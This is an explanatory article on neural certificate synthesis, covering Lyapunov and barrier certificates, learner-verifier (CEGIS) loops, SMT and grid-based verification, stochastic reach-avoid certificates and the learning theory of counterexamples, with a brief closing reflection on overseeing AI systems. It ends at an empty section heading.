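# Learner and verifier loops as a model for overseeing learned systems

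## Certificates, learners and verifiers

Neural certificate synthesis is a family of methods for proving that a machine under automatic control, such as a drone or a robot arm, will behave as its designers require. These methods train a neural network to serve as the proof, and a separate program checks whether the proof holds. They draw on control theory, which studies how to steer machines, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

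Proof is needed because testing can't cover every case. Suppose a trained network lands a drone. Its makers can simulate ten thousand starting positions, and the drone may land safely from every one. But position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many other starting points, and the drone could crash from any of them. The makers want a claim that covers them all. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest tools in the field, which uses samples only to reject bad candidate certificates quickly. A candidate that passes on every sample must still be proved correct.

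### A system and its properties

Press down on the corner of a parked car and let go. The body rises, overshoots a little and settles. Two numbers describe it at any moment: its height h above the resting level and its vertical speed s. Together they make up the *state*. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the state's rate of change from the state itself. With convenient constants for the spring and the shock absorber, the rule is

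dh/dt = s,  ds/dt = −h − s.

The spring pulls the body back in proportion to its displacement, and the shock absorber resists the body's motion in proportion to its speed. The equations describing this motion are the *system model*, which stands in for the real car in any proof. A *trajectory* is the path the state follows from some starting point. A *property* is a claim about trajectories, for instance that the car always comes to rest or that the body never hits the rubber stops.

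If a motor replaces the shock absorber and a neural network sets the motor's force from h and s, the network becomes one more term in the dynamics. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) explains that once engineers choose a controller, the controller and machine form a single system, dx/dt = f(x), where x is the whole state. The questions about rest and rubber stops stay the same, but they are much harder to answer because f now contains a neural network.

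### Turning trajectories into inequalities

A student can solve the equations for the plain suspension and read off every trajectory, but nobody can do this for most nonlinear systems. A *certificate* avoids the need to solve the equations. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state, and its *certificate conditions* are inequalities on that number and its rate of change, checked one state at a time. By the chain rule, the rate of change at a state x is ∇V(x)·f(x), the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity the dynamics give the state, so computing it requires no simulation. If the inequalities hold at every state in a region, a theorem links them to the behaviour of whole trajectories.

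The oldest kind of certificate is the *Lyapunov function*, which proves stability: a system that starts near its resting point x\* stays near it and eventually returns. Edwards and colleagues give the conditions as

- V(x\*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x in the region,
- dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state x in the region.

V is lowest at the resting point and falls along every trajectory. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares V to stored energy, which decreases until it reaches its minimum.

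Energy, E = ½h² + ½s², is the natural guess for the car too, but it fails the last condition, which requires a strict decrease. Its rate of change is −s², which is zero whenever the body is momentarily still at the top or bottom of a bounce. The state h = 1, s = 0 is therefore a *counterexample*, a specific case that breaks a condition. The car does come to rest, but this proof of it fails. The function V = h² + hs + s² works because its rate of change is exactly −V. Anyone can check this in three lines of algebra without knowing how to find the extra term hs.

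Stability does not imply safety. A stable system can stray a long way before it returns, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, point out, and it may pass through something dangerous on the way. For safety the usual tool is the *barrier certificate*, a function B with these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- dB/dt = ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

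*Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea as a proof by induction. The system starts with B at or below zero. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to raise B above zero, but B is always falling when it equals zero. The argument covers the system's whole future.

Suppose the car is released from rest up to 5 centimetres from its normal level, and the stops are 10 centimetres from that level. With h measured in units of 10 centimetres, we can use B = h² + hs + s² − ½. At the start, s is zero and h² is at most ¼, so B is at most −¼. At the stops or beyond, h² + hs + s² is at least ¾ whatever the speed, so B is at least ¼. Where B is zero, its rate of change is −½, so B cannot rise from negative to positive. The car therefore never reaches the stops from any of these starting positions.

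Without the strict sign in the last barrier condition, an unsafe system can meet all the conditions. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004), which brought these functions into safety verification, requires in its first theorem only that B not rise where it equals zero. Suppose a point starts at x = −1 and moves right at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, and x = 1 is unsafe. The function B = x³ meets the weaker condition because its slope at zero is zero, but the point still passes through zero and reaches the unsafe state. The paper's alternative version, in which B may not rise anywhere, is correct, and so is the strict form above. The weaker form also appears in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020). Checking the candidate cannot expose this mistake, because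 the candidate does meet the conditions and the error is in the theorem.

### Who proposes and who checks

The field divides the work of finding the function between two components. The *learner* proposes candidates, usually by training a neural network until it meets the conditions at a finite set of sample states. The *verifier* accepts or rejects each candidate. When it rejects one, it returns a counterexample if it can, which the learner adds to its data before proposing a new candidate. This loop is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS.

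The loop's results can be trusted only if the verifier is *sound*, which means that it never accepts a false claim. The learner can make mistakes. Peruffo and colleagues train theirs quickly and loosely, because a bad candidate only wastes time. A verifier is *complete* if it accepts every true claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that accepts enough true claims to be useful.

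A kind of certificate is also called "complete" if every system with the property has a certificate of that kind. Edwards and colleagues note that every safe system has a barrier certificate of the strict form. Polynomial Lyapunov functions are not complete. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y as an example. This system settles to rest from every starting point, but no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane. Chang and colleagues cite such cases as a reason to try neural networks, which can take a wider range of shapes.

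Most verifiers in this field are *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers*, programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The formula describes a failure, meaning a state in the region where V is not positive or does not decrease, so any solution is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no counterexample exists anywhere in the region, including between the samples.

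Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is in effect a tiny neural network, g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2. Is it ever negative when x is zero or more? A solver that can handle such functions returns "unsat", and that one word covers infinitely many values of x. (The restriction on x is needed: at x = −1 the function is about −0.39.)

Solvers do not always give a definite answer. They can run out of time, and some return "δ-sat", which means only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution. Cao and colleagues count that as neither a proof nor a refutation. A verifier also does not have to be an SMT solver. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) instead uses an optimisation program with both integer and continuous variables.

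Another way to check is to use a *proof kernel*, the small program at the centre of a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a program writes out a mathematical proof in a formal language, and the kernel checks each step. One can rely on the kernel without trusting whatever wrote the proof, whereas with an SMT solver one usually has to trust the whole solver.

Cao and colleagues use both solvers and Lean proofs. In one of their examples, a barrier condition contained a cosine and ranged over an unbounded plane. Only one of their four solvers could accept the problem, and it gave no answer in 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a Lean proof that passed on the third attempt, after one failure over the name of a missing lemma and another over a mismatched argument. Their software also rejects any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step, or that adds axioms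 beyond the standard ones. Without that rule, an untrusted author could assume the conclusion.

They also have the kernel check the theorems that derive properties from certificate conditions. This prevents the kind of error that led people to accept the weak barrier condition.

### Where the loop came from

The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published his theory of stability in 1892, and for most of the following century engineers built Lyapunov functions by hand, using physical intuition about energy. A quadratic function always suffices for linear systems, but Abate and colleagues observe that there is no general method for constructing Lyapunov functions for nonlinear ones.

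Numerical optimisation was later used for part of the search. Prajna and Jadbabaie looked for polynomials that are sums of squares. These cannot be negative, so the method turned a hard question about signs into one that standard software can solve. But the software rounds numbers, so a candidate that looks right to many decimal places may still violate a condition somewhere. Abate and colleagues therefore class these methods as numerically unsound.

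The loop came from computer programming. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a "sketch", a program with holes in it, alongside a slow but obviously correct version. One of their examples finds the rightmost zero in a string of bits. The programmer remembers that the trick has the form "not (x + something) and (x + something)" but has forgotten the constants, and the synthesizer fills them in as 0 and 1. One solver looks for constants that give the right output on the inputs collected so far. A second solver looks for an input on which those constants fail, and adds it to the collection. Using this loop, the tool produced the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard cipher, in about an hour.

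Finding constants that work for all inputs has the same logical form as finding certificate weights that work at all states. The loop was bound to end for a sketch because it had finitely many possible inputs, but this argument doesn't apply to a physical system, which has infinitely many states. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (2008), a follow-up by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík on programs whose parts run at the same time, uses the name CEGIS.

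Control engineers then took up the idea. In *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) ran a learner and a verifier over polynomial candidates. They added an untrusted "demonstrator", an existing controller that gives the learner the control input it would apply at each counterexample.

Neural networks began to replace the polynomials in about 2019, when Chang and colleagues first presented a method for training a controller and its Lyapunov function together. For an inverted pendulum, which is roughly a broom balanced on a palm, they proved the function valid at every state within a distance of 6 from upright, except in a tiny ball around the balance point. The sum-of-squares method had certified an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide. Abate and colleagues soon removed the need to exclude the ball for systems with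 polynomial dynamics, and Peruffo and colleagues extended the loop to barrier certificates.

In the version that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, a language model proposes the formulas. It found certificates that passed every check for 81 of 105 test systems. Over twenty years, the learner has been a logic solver, an optimiser, a neural network in training and a language model. These changes did not weaken the guarantee, because it never depended on the learner.

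People who oversee AI systems would like to be able to check work without having to trust the system that produced it. They must often judge work they could not have produced themselves, such as a long proof or a large body of code, and they have no good way to inspect the system to see whether it is trustworthy. But much of what they judge comes with no inequalities to check, and the verifier may be another trained model or a tired person. It is therefore an open question how much they can learn from a field that relies on proof, since they mostly have to work without it.

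## How the loop finds and checks a certificate

A system with two variables is small enough to run the whole loop by hand. Let the dynamics be

dx/dt = −x + 3y,  dy/dt = −y.

The variable y shrinks to zero whatever x does. Left to itself x would shrink too, but y keeps pushing it until y has almost gone. Every trajectory ends at the origin, and the task is to prove this with a Lyapunov function of the form

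V = x² + c·y²,

in which the learner chooses only the number c. Any positive c makes V positive away from the origin, so the only condition in doubt is that V falls. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2x² + 6xy − 2c·y².

The middle term is positive whenever x and y have the same sign, so c must be large enough to offset it.

Suppose the learner starts with two sample states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With c = 1, dV/dt is −2 at both, so the learner proposes c = 1. The verifier has to check every state, and it returns (1, 1) as a counterexample. There x² grows at a rate of 4 while y² shrinks at a rate of 2, so dV/dt is 4 − 2c. This is 2 when c = 1 and negative only if c exceeds 2.

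The learner adds (1, 1) to its samples and proposes c = 2.1, which passes at all three samples. The verifier returns (1.5, 1), where dV/dt is 4.5 − 2c, or 0.3 when c = 2.1. So c must exceed 2.25 for dV/dt to be negative there.

The learner now proposes c = 3, and this time the verifier can prove the condition with a discriminant. Factor out −2 to get

dV/dt = −2(x² − 3xy + 3y²).

For any fixed nonzero y, the bracket is a quadratic in x with discriminant 9y² − 12y² = −3y². This is negative, so the bracket is always positive. When y is zero, the bracket is x². V therefore falls at every state except the origin, and the verifier accepts.

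For a general c the discriminant is (9 − 4c)y², so c works exactly when it is above 2.25. The state (1.5, 1) happened to give this exact limit because it lies on the line where a small c does worst. The state (1, 1) gave a looser limit, which still allowed the learner's second mistake.

### Early neural experiments

In 2020 Abate and colleagues ran the same loop with the weights of a neural network in place of c. Their demonstration used dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, the system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole plane, and asked for a proof only inside a disc of radius 100. The network had two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so the candidate was

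V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

It has no constant terms, so V is zero at the origin whatever the weights are. The learner found the weights by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the candidate breaks its conditions at the samples. The loss penalised a sample if dV/dt was above −0.01 or V was below 0.01. It also slightly rewarded samples that did better than these limits, so that training didn't stop at candidates that barely met the conditions.

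To check each candidate, the SMT solver Z3 held the weights fixed and searched the disc for violations of the two inequalities, using a separate query for each. Z3 found one counterexample to each of the first two candidates and returned "unsat" to both queries for the third.

A formula of this shape can work on the disc but not on the plane, because no single weight on y² is enough for every radius. V = x² + 2,500y² falls everywhere in the disc of radius 100 except at the origin, but a disc twice as wide needs a weight about four times as large.

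Abate and colleagues then compared methods on four systems, using only states with no negative coordinates. Their loop covered a radius of 500 in 12 seconds for the system above, and radii of 100, 1,000 and 1,000 in 0.29, 0.32 and 33 seconds for the other three. The similar neural method of Chang and colleagues did not get beyond a radius of 1 on any of the four. Sum-of-squares software covered a larger radius than the loop on the first system, 800, but reached only 25 on the second, and Z3 ran out of time checking its answers for the last two. The loop's running time also depended on the size of the network. At a radius of 500, it timed out with two hidden neurons, took 12 seconds with 50 and took more than six minutes with 200.

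Peruffo and colleagues did the same for barrier certificates, on eight systems with up to eight variables. For one of these, an aircraft steering around an obstacle, the learner trained for 20 seconds on 500 samples and the solver accepted the result in a hundredth of a second. An earlier neural method, which trained on about two million evenly spaced samples and ran the verifier only at the end, needed 53 minutes of training and 17 minutes of checking. The eight-variable system took 96 seconds of training and 75 seconds of checking.

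Peruffo and colleagues attribute the speed to starting with few samples and adding counterexamples. But the aircraft's certificate passed in the first round, without any counterexamples, so the gain there must have come from the small data set and the design of the loss. Six of the other seven systems needed at least one counterexample, though only one of them took more than two rounds. The solver also tested only the weaker barrier condition, so a pass proves safety only if B's gradient is nonzero wherever B is zero.

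### A certificate for systems with randomness

In all these examples the state fixes exactly what happens next. A real drone meets gusts of wind, and the equations its designers use are only approximate. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe a loop that allows for this. Time moves in steps, and the next state is

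xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ),

where uₜ is the action the controller takes and ωₜ is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at each step from a known distribution. The controller π is a neural network that turns the state into an action, so uₜ = π(xₜ).

The specification defines a target region, an unsafe region and a probability p. From every permitted starting state, the system must have a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe region. The learner has to produce a controller that meets this requirement and a certificate V that proves it does.

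No useful V can fall at every step, because a bad enough gust may raise it. The certificate instead has to fall on average. In probability theory a *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one, and Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, built their certificate on this idea. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

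- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state,
- for some fixed ε > 0, E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The E in the last condition stands for the expected value over the random disturbance ω.

If p = 0.99, then 1/(1 − p) is 100. V starts at 1 or less and must reach 100 before the system can be unsafe. V is like the money held by a gambler who takes one dollar and no credit into a casino where every game loses money on average. Suppose she goes home if she reaches 100 dollars, and let q be the chance that she does. Since she can't go into debt, her expected holding at the end is at least 100q. But games that lose money on average can't raise her expected holding above the dollar she started with, so 100q is at most 1, and q is at most 1/100.

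The "no credit" rule corresponds to the first condition, and the argument fails without it. A gambler with credit could bet 99 dollars on a fair coin and end up with 100 dollars half the time.

The formal proof tracks a quantity that equals V until one of two things happens. If the system reaches the target, the quantity drops to 0 and stays there. If V reaches 1/(1 − p) first, the quantity stops at 1/(1 − p). Both changes can only lower the quantity, so it is still a supermartingale. By a classical inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its expected starting value divided by λ. Here the starting value is at most 1 and λ is 1/(1 − p), so the probability that V reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system reaches the target is at most 1 − p. This bound holds over unlimited time.

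The argument for reaching the target relies on the fixed decrease ε. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps before one of the two endings is at most 1/ε. The system therefore reaches one of them with probability 1. Since the bad ending has probability at most 1 − p, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

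The bound is cautious because it counts every trajectory on which V reaches 100 as a failure, including those that never become unsafe. It also can't certify complete safety, because the threshold 1/(1 − p) is infinite at p = 1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore allow p = 1 only when there is no unsafe region.

### Checking every state from a grid

The verifier doesn't need to check the first condition. The learner applies softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), to the output of V's network, so V is never negative.

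For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and uses *interval arithmetic*. It takes the range of inputs in each cell and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output of the network. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x is between 0 and 1, the first part is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −0.5 and 1. The true range is only 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two parts as independent even though both depend on the same x, so its ranges are often too wide. But they are never too narrow, so if the upper end is at most 1 in every cell that touches the starting region, V is at most 1 at every starting state.

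The expected decrease is harder to check because an SMT solver would need a formula for the expected value of V after a random step, and nobody knows how to write one for neural networks in general. Chatterjee and colleagues instead check the condition at grid points, where they require a larger decrease than the certificate needs.

The size of this margin depends on how fast the functions can change. A *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on how far a function's output can move for each unit its input moves. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, and choose the grid so that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. Distance here means the sum of the differences in each coordinate. At each grid point x̃ where the condition matters, the verifier requires

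E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τ·K, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The constant K comes from comparing a grid point x̃ with a state x at most τ away. The controller's actions at the two points differ by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. For any given disturbance, the next states then differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, so V at the next state can be higher by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ when starting from x. V at x itself can be lower than at x̃ by up to L_V·τ. Both differences reduce the decrease in V, and their bounds add up to τ·K. If V falls by more than τ·K from x̃, it therefore also falls from every state within τ of x̃.

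The grid is finite, so there is a smallest amount by which any of its points beats the margin. That amount serves as the ε in the fourth condition.

Suppose L_V is 2, L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5. Then K is 5, and with τ = 0.01 the margin is 0.05. At some grid point V is 0.80.

- If the expected next value is 0.70, V falls by 0.10. The point passes, and V falls by at least 0.05 at every state within 0.01 of it.
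- If the expected next value is 0.77, V falls by 0.03. The certificate condition holds at the point itself but the check fails, because V might rise at a neighbour. Halving τ cuts the margin to 0.025, and the point then passes.
- If the expected next value is 0.82, V rises. The candidate is wrong, and no grid can save it.

The verifier can't compute the expected next value exactly, even at a single point, so it uses an upper bound. It divides the possible disturbances into cells, uses interval arithmetic to find the highest value V could take after any disturbance in each cell, and averages these by the cells' probabilities. If half the disturbances lead to at most 0.6 and the other half to at most 0.9, the expected value is at most 0.75. (The formula that Chatterjee and colleagues print weights the cells by volume, which is right in general only for noise spread evenly over a region of volume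 one. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, weight them by probability.)

L_V and L_π are also estimates. Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, and a loose bound makes the margin larger than necessary. Badings and colleagues compare two bounds for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The usual method, which multiplies a bound for each layer, gives 10. Their method gives 4, which is the exact value.

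A higher p requires a larger Lipschitz constant L_V. V must rise from at most 1 in the starting region to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region, so L_V must be at least the difference between these values divided by the distance between the regions. In one of the test systems of Žikelić and colleagues, the regions are 1.15 apart, so L_V must be at least 86 for p = 0.99 and about 870,000 for p = 0.999999. The margin grows in proportion to L_V, and only a much finer grid can reduce it.

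Badings and colleagues get round this by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The thresholds become 0 at the starting states and log(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe ones, and the decrease condition becomes

log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

The exponential of such a V is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same theorem applies. The minimum steepness for the system above is now 4 for p = 0.99 and 12 for p = 0.999999. With this change and the tighter Lipschitz bounds, Badings and colleagues could prove specifications with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

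### Training the controller and the certificate together

The learner's loss copies the verifier's conditions. It runs over three stored sets of states: starting states, unsafe states, and states outside the target. A coarse grid supplies the first members of each. The loss is a sum of these terms:

- *Initial.* The largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over the stored starting states. A starting state where V is 1.3 contributes 0.3.
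- *Unsafe.* The largest value of max(1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0) over the stored unsafe states. With p = 0.99, an unsafe state where V is only 60 contributes 40.
- *Decrease.* The average, over the stored states outside the target, of max(M(x) − V(x) + τ·K, 0). Here M(x) is the mean value of V after N randomly drawn disturbances.
- *Lipschitz.* A penalty on each network whose Lipschitz bound exceeds a chosen limit.

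The decrease term includes the margin τ·K, so the learner trains toward the condition the verifier will test, which is stricter than the certificate condition. The learner uses random draws where the verifier uses a guaranteed bound. This takes much less computation, and a candidate that meets the condition only because of lucky draws will still fail verification. The Lipschitz penalty makes the networks smoother so that a coarser grid is enough to check them, but it has no bearing on whether V is a valid certificate.

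The example of 0.3 against 40 shows that an error in the unsafe region can far outweigh an error in the starting region. Badings and colleagues divide their unsafe term by its threshold, which puts the two on a similar scale.

Only the decrease term and the penalty on the controller's own steepness depend on the controller. If V rises on average from some state, the learner can lower V at the states the system moves to, or change the controller so that the system moves somewhere else. Gradient descent does both at once, so the final controller is one that the learner has altered to make its safety provable.

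Training two networks at once can be unstable, so the learner first trains the controller alone by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target region and −1 in the unsafe region.

After each round of training, the verifier runs its checks. If a grid point outside the target fails the decrease check and V is below 1/(1 − p) there, the loop adds it to the stored states outside the target. If a cell fails the check on starting or unsafe states, the loop adds any of its corners in that region to the corresponding set. The learner then trains both networks again on the larger sets. The new candidate may be worse than the old one, and the process is not guaranteed to end. If time runs out, the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "unknown", which does not show whether the controller meets its specification.

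A failed grid point is not always a real violation. The point (1, 1) in the hand example was one, but the point where V fell by 0.03 needed only a finer grid. Zikelic (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, calls counterexamples of the second kind spurious and refines the grid around them. As long as every failure might be spurious, the verifier used by Badings and colleagues divides the affected cells and checks again without retraining the learner. Once it finds a state that does break a condition, it stops refining and sends all the failures back for training.

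Žikelić and colleagues tried the method on three control problems with two state variables each. It certified a success probability of at least 93.3% for a linear system with limits on its control, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum with noise, and 90.4% for an agent steering between two obstacles. The controllers may well succeed more often.

They compared this with a simpler approach that first looks for a certificate of reaching the target, ignoring the unsafe region, and then calculates the safety probability it implies. This gave 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the obstacles. The safety probability depends on how high the certificate is in the unsafe region, and training it only to fall towards the target does not require it to be high there.

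A second experiment started from poorly trained controllers, with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. When the learner could train only the certificate, it failed on all three problems. When it could also adjust the controller, it certified 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% for the obstacles after three, but still failed on the pendulum. It is unclear why the learner failed with fixed controllers. Some of them may have been unsafe, in which case no certificate existed, or the learner may not have found one in time. This question matters less in joint training, because the learner no longer has to certify one particular controller. But as the pendulum shows, joint training still needs a reasonable controller to start from.

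### What different verifiers accept and return

The choice of verifier limits which systems and certificates the loop can handle and determines what the learner gets back when a candidate fails.

| Verifier | What it can check | If the candidate passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver for polynomials (Z3) | Polynomial dynamics and certificates | "unsat" | A state that really breaks a condition |
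| SMT solver with a tolerance (dReal) | Also exponentials, sines and tanh | "unsat" | A state that breaks a slightly loosened condition |
| Grid with interval bounds | Networks and dynamics with known Lipschitz constants, on a bounded region, with randomness | Every point and cell meets the stricter test | Points and cells that fail, some of them spurious |
| Sum-of-squares program | Polynomial dynamics and certificates | Coefficients, subject to rounding | No candidate and no counterexample |

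Like Chatterjee and colleagues, Edwards and colleagues train controllers and certificates together, but for systems without randomness, and they check them with SMT solvers. They choose the solver based on the functions involved. Z3 is enough if everything is a polynomial, while dReal and a few others can also handle functions such as tanh. Abate and colleagues gave their networks squared activations, which are unusual in machine learning, so that V would be a polynomial and Z3 could give an exact answer whether the certificate's conditions hold or fail.

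A spurious counterexample from dReal does not weaken the guarantee. Peruffo and colleagues add it to the training data, where it pushes the learner towards a candidate that satisfies the condition by a larger margin. The same is true of spurious failures on a grid.

Sum-of-squares programs work differently, because they search for the certificate and the proof at the same time. The hand example shows what such a proof looks like. With c = 3, the bracket in dV/dt can be written as

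x² − 3xy + 3y² = (x − 1.5y)² + 0.75y².

Anyone can check the equation by multiplying it out. An optimiser could find 1.5, 0.75 and c, but when c is near its limit, rounding could make the proof invalid. If the optimiser returned c = 2.2499999 instead of 2.25, V would rise in a thin wedge of states around the line x = 1.5y.

Peruffo and colleagues tested how often this sort of software can be trusted by running it on their eight barrier problems. It produced candidates for five, all within half a minute. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another, and could not decide the remaining three within a minute. The undecided candidates had long decimal coefficients of very different sizes, which SMT solvers handle badly even after rounding. For those three systems, the neural learner had produced barrier certificates that Z3 could check in time. So the form of a learner's candidate can affect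 whether the verifier reaches a verdict.

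## What counterexamples teach the learner, and when the loop ends

The verifier rejects bad candidates and returns counterexamples that show why they fail. Soundness depends only on the rejections, because a verifier that returned just "yes" or "no" would still never accept a false certificate. The counterexamples affect how soon the learner finds a certificate, and sometimes whether it finds one at all.

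A learner can sometimes find a correct candidate from the verifier's refusals alone. In the linear example, where c has to exceed 2.25, a learner that tried c = 1, 2 and 3 in turn would succeed on the third attempt without looking at a counterexample. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) describes three strategies that reach a correct candidate in finitely many rounds if one exists, and two of them need only yes-or-no answers. But a refusal without a counterexample may eliminate only one candidate, and a network with 50 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10⁵⁰ possible settings.

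Program verification gives a good measure of how much counterexamples save. To prove that a loop in a program is correct, one usually needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. It plays the same part as a barrier certificate. Neider (2022), in *Intelligent Formal Methods*, describes three kinds of counterexample, one for each condition on an invariant:

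- A *positive* counterexample is a possible starting state where the candidate is false. Every later candidate must be true there.
- A *negative* counterexample is a state where the candidate is true and the loop ends, but the result is wrong. Every later candidate must be false there.
- An *implication* counterexample is a pair of states. One pass of the loop leads from the first to the second, and the candidate is true in the first but false in the second. Any later candidate that is true in the first must also be true in the second.

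Suppose the invariant must consist of some of n given statements joined by "and", which allows 2ⁿ combinations. An algorithm called Houdini starts with all n statements and drops those that a counterexample rules out. Neider, Garg and colleagues note in *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) that it finishes within n + 1 rounds. With 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but Houdini needs at most 101 rounds.

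### Do better counterexamples help?

Jha and Seshia (2015) study such loops in general in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. Their learner searches a *concept class*, a set of candidates, each of which is a set of examples, such as the behaviours a program allows. The learner can find out about the specification only by putting certain types of question to an oracle. In CEGIS, it asks for examples that belong to the target set, and it asks whether its candidate contains anything outside that set.

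The loop must end if the concept class is finite and every round rules out at least one candidate. It may not end if the class is infinite, though a single counterexample can still be enough to identify the target. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) shows this with an infinite list of strings, where the target is either the whole list or the list with one string missing. Examples from the target can never show which it is, because a string that has not come up yet may come up later. But if the learner proposes the whole list, the verifier either accepts it or returns the missing string.

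Programmers find bugs more easily from small failing cases, so a learner might also do better with small counterexamples. Jha and Seshia compare three restricted verifiers with one that returns arbitrary counterexamples, and ask which classes a learner can still learn.

| Counterexamples returned | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | No difference | No difference |
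| Only those below a fixed size | Masters fewer classes | Masters fewer classes |
| Only those smaller than the largest target example so far | Masters fewer classes | Gains some classes and loses others |

It makes no difference whether the verifier returns the smallest counterexample, because the learner can find it itself. If the verifier returns the number 12, the learner can propose each smaller member of its candidate as a single-element set, in increasing order. The first one the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample.

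A fixed size limit does harm. If the verifier reports only counterexamples among the first 100 strings and the missing string is number 5,000, the learner is back to examples that settle nothing. The limit in the last row does harm when the target is either all the whole numbers or all those up to some maximum. Every counterexample is then larger than every target example, so the verifier never reports one. (The classes that Jha and Seshia use to prove these two losses can in fact be learned from target examples alone, but the results hold for the classes given here.)

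The gain in the last row is stranger. A learner with finite memory can't store every example it receives. But if the verifier's answers depend on the largest example so far, the learner can propose larger and larger numbers already known to be wrong until the verifier stops rejecting them. It can then use the point where the rejections stop to decide how far to search for the examples it didn't store.

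These results are about whether the learner ever gets there, and they leave speed open.

### How many examples a learner needs

The *teaching dimension* of a concept class measures how many labelled examples a helpful teacher would have to give. Each candidate has a smallest number of examples that rules out all the others, and the teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers.

Suppose at most one of four closed boxes holds a coin. There are five candidates: the coin is in box 1, 2, 3 or 4, or all the boxes are empty. The teacher can teach "box 3" by opening box 3, but has to open all four boxes to teach "all empty", because the coin could be in any box that stays closed. The teaching dimension is therefore 4.

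Jha and Seshia state that when only one candidate is correct, the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs for the hardest target. This is true if the examples alone must identify the target. They also state it for loops in which the verifier can confirm a correct candidate, but the box example shows that it is false there. A learner that first proposes "all empty" either gets a "yes", which replaces four examples, or gets back the box with the coin, so it never needs more than one counterexample.

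The bound does hold for a method they describe for cases where a full check is impractical, such as working out what a piece of disguised malware does. The learner checks whether any other candidate fits the examples so far. If one does, the learner gets an input on which the two candidates differ and requests the right answer for it. It stops when only one candidate fits.

Certificates are usually easier in this respect, because many candidates are correct. In the linear example, any c above 2.25 works, so a learner whose first guess is 3 needs no counterexamples.

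### How the loop can run for ever

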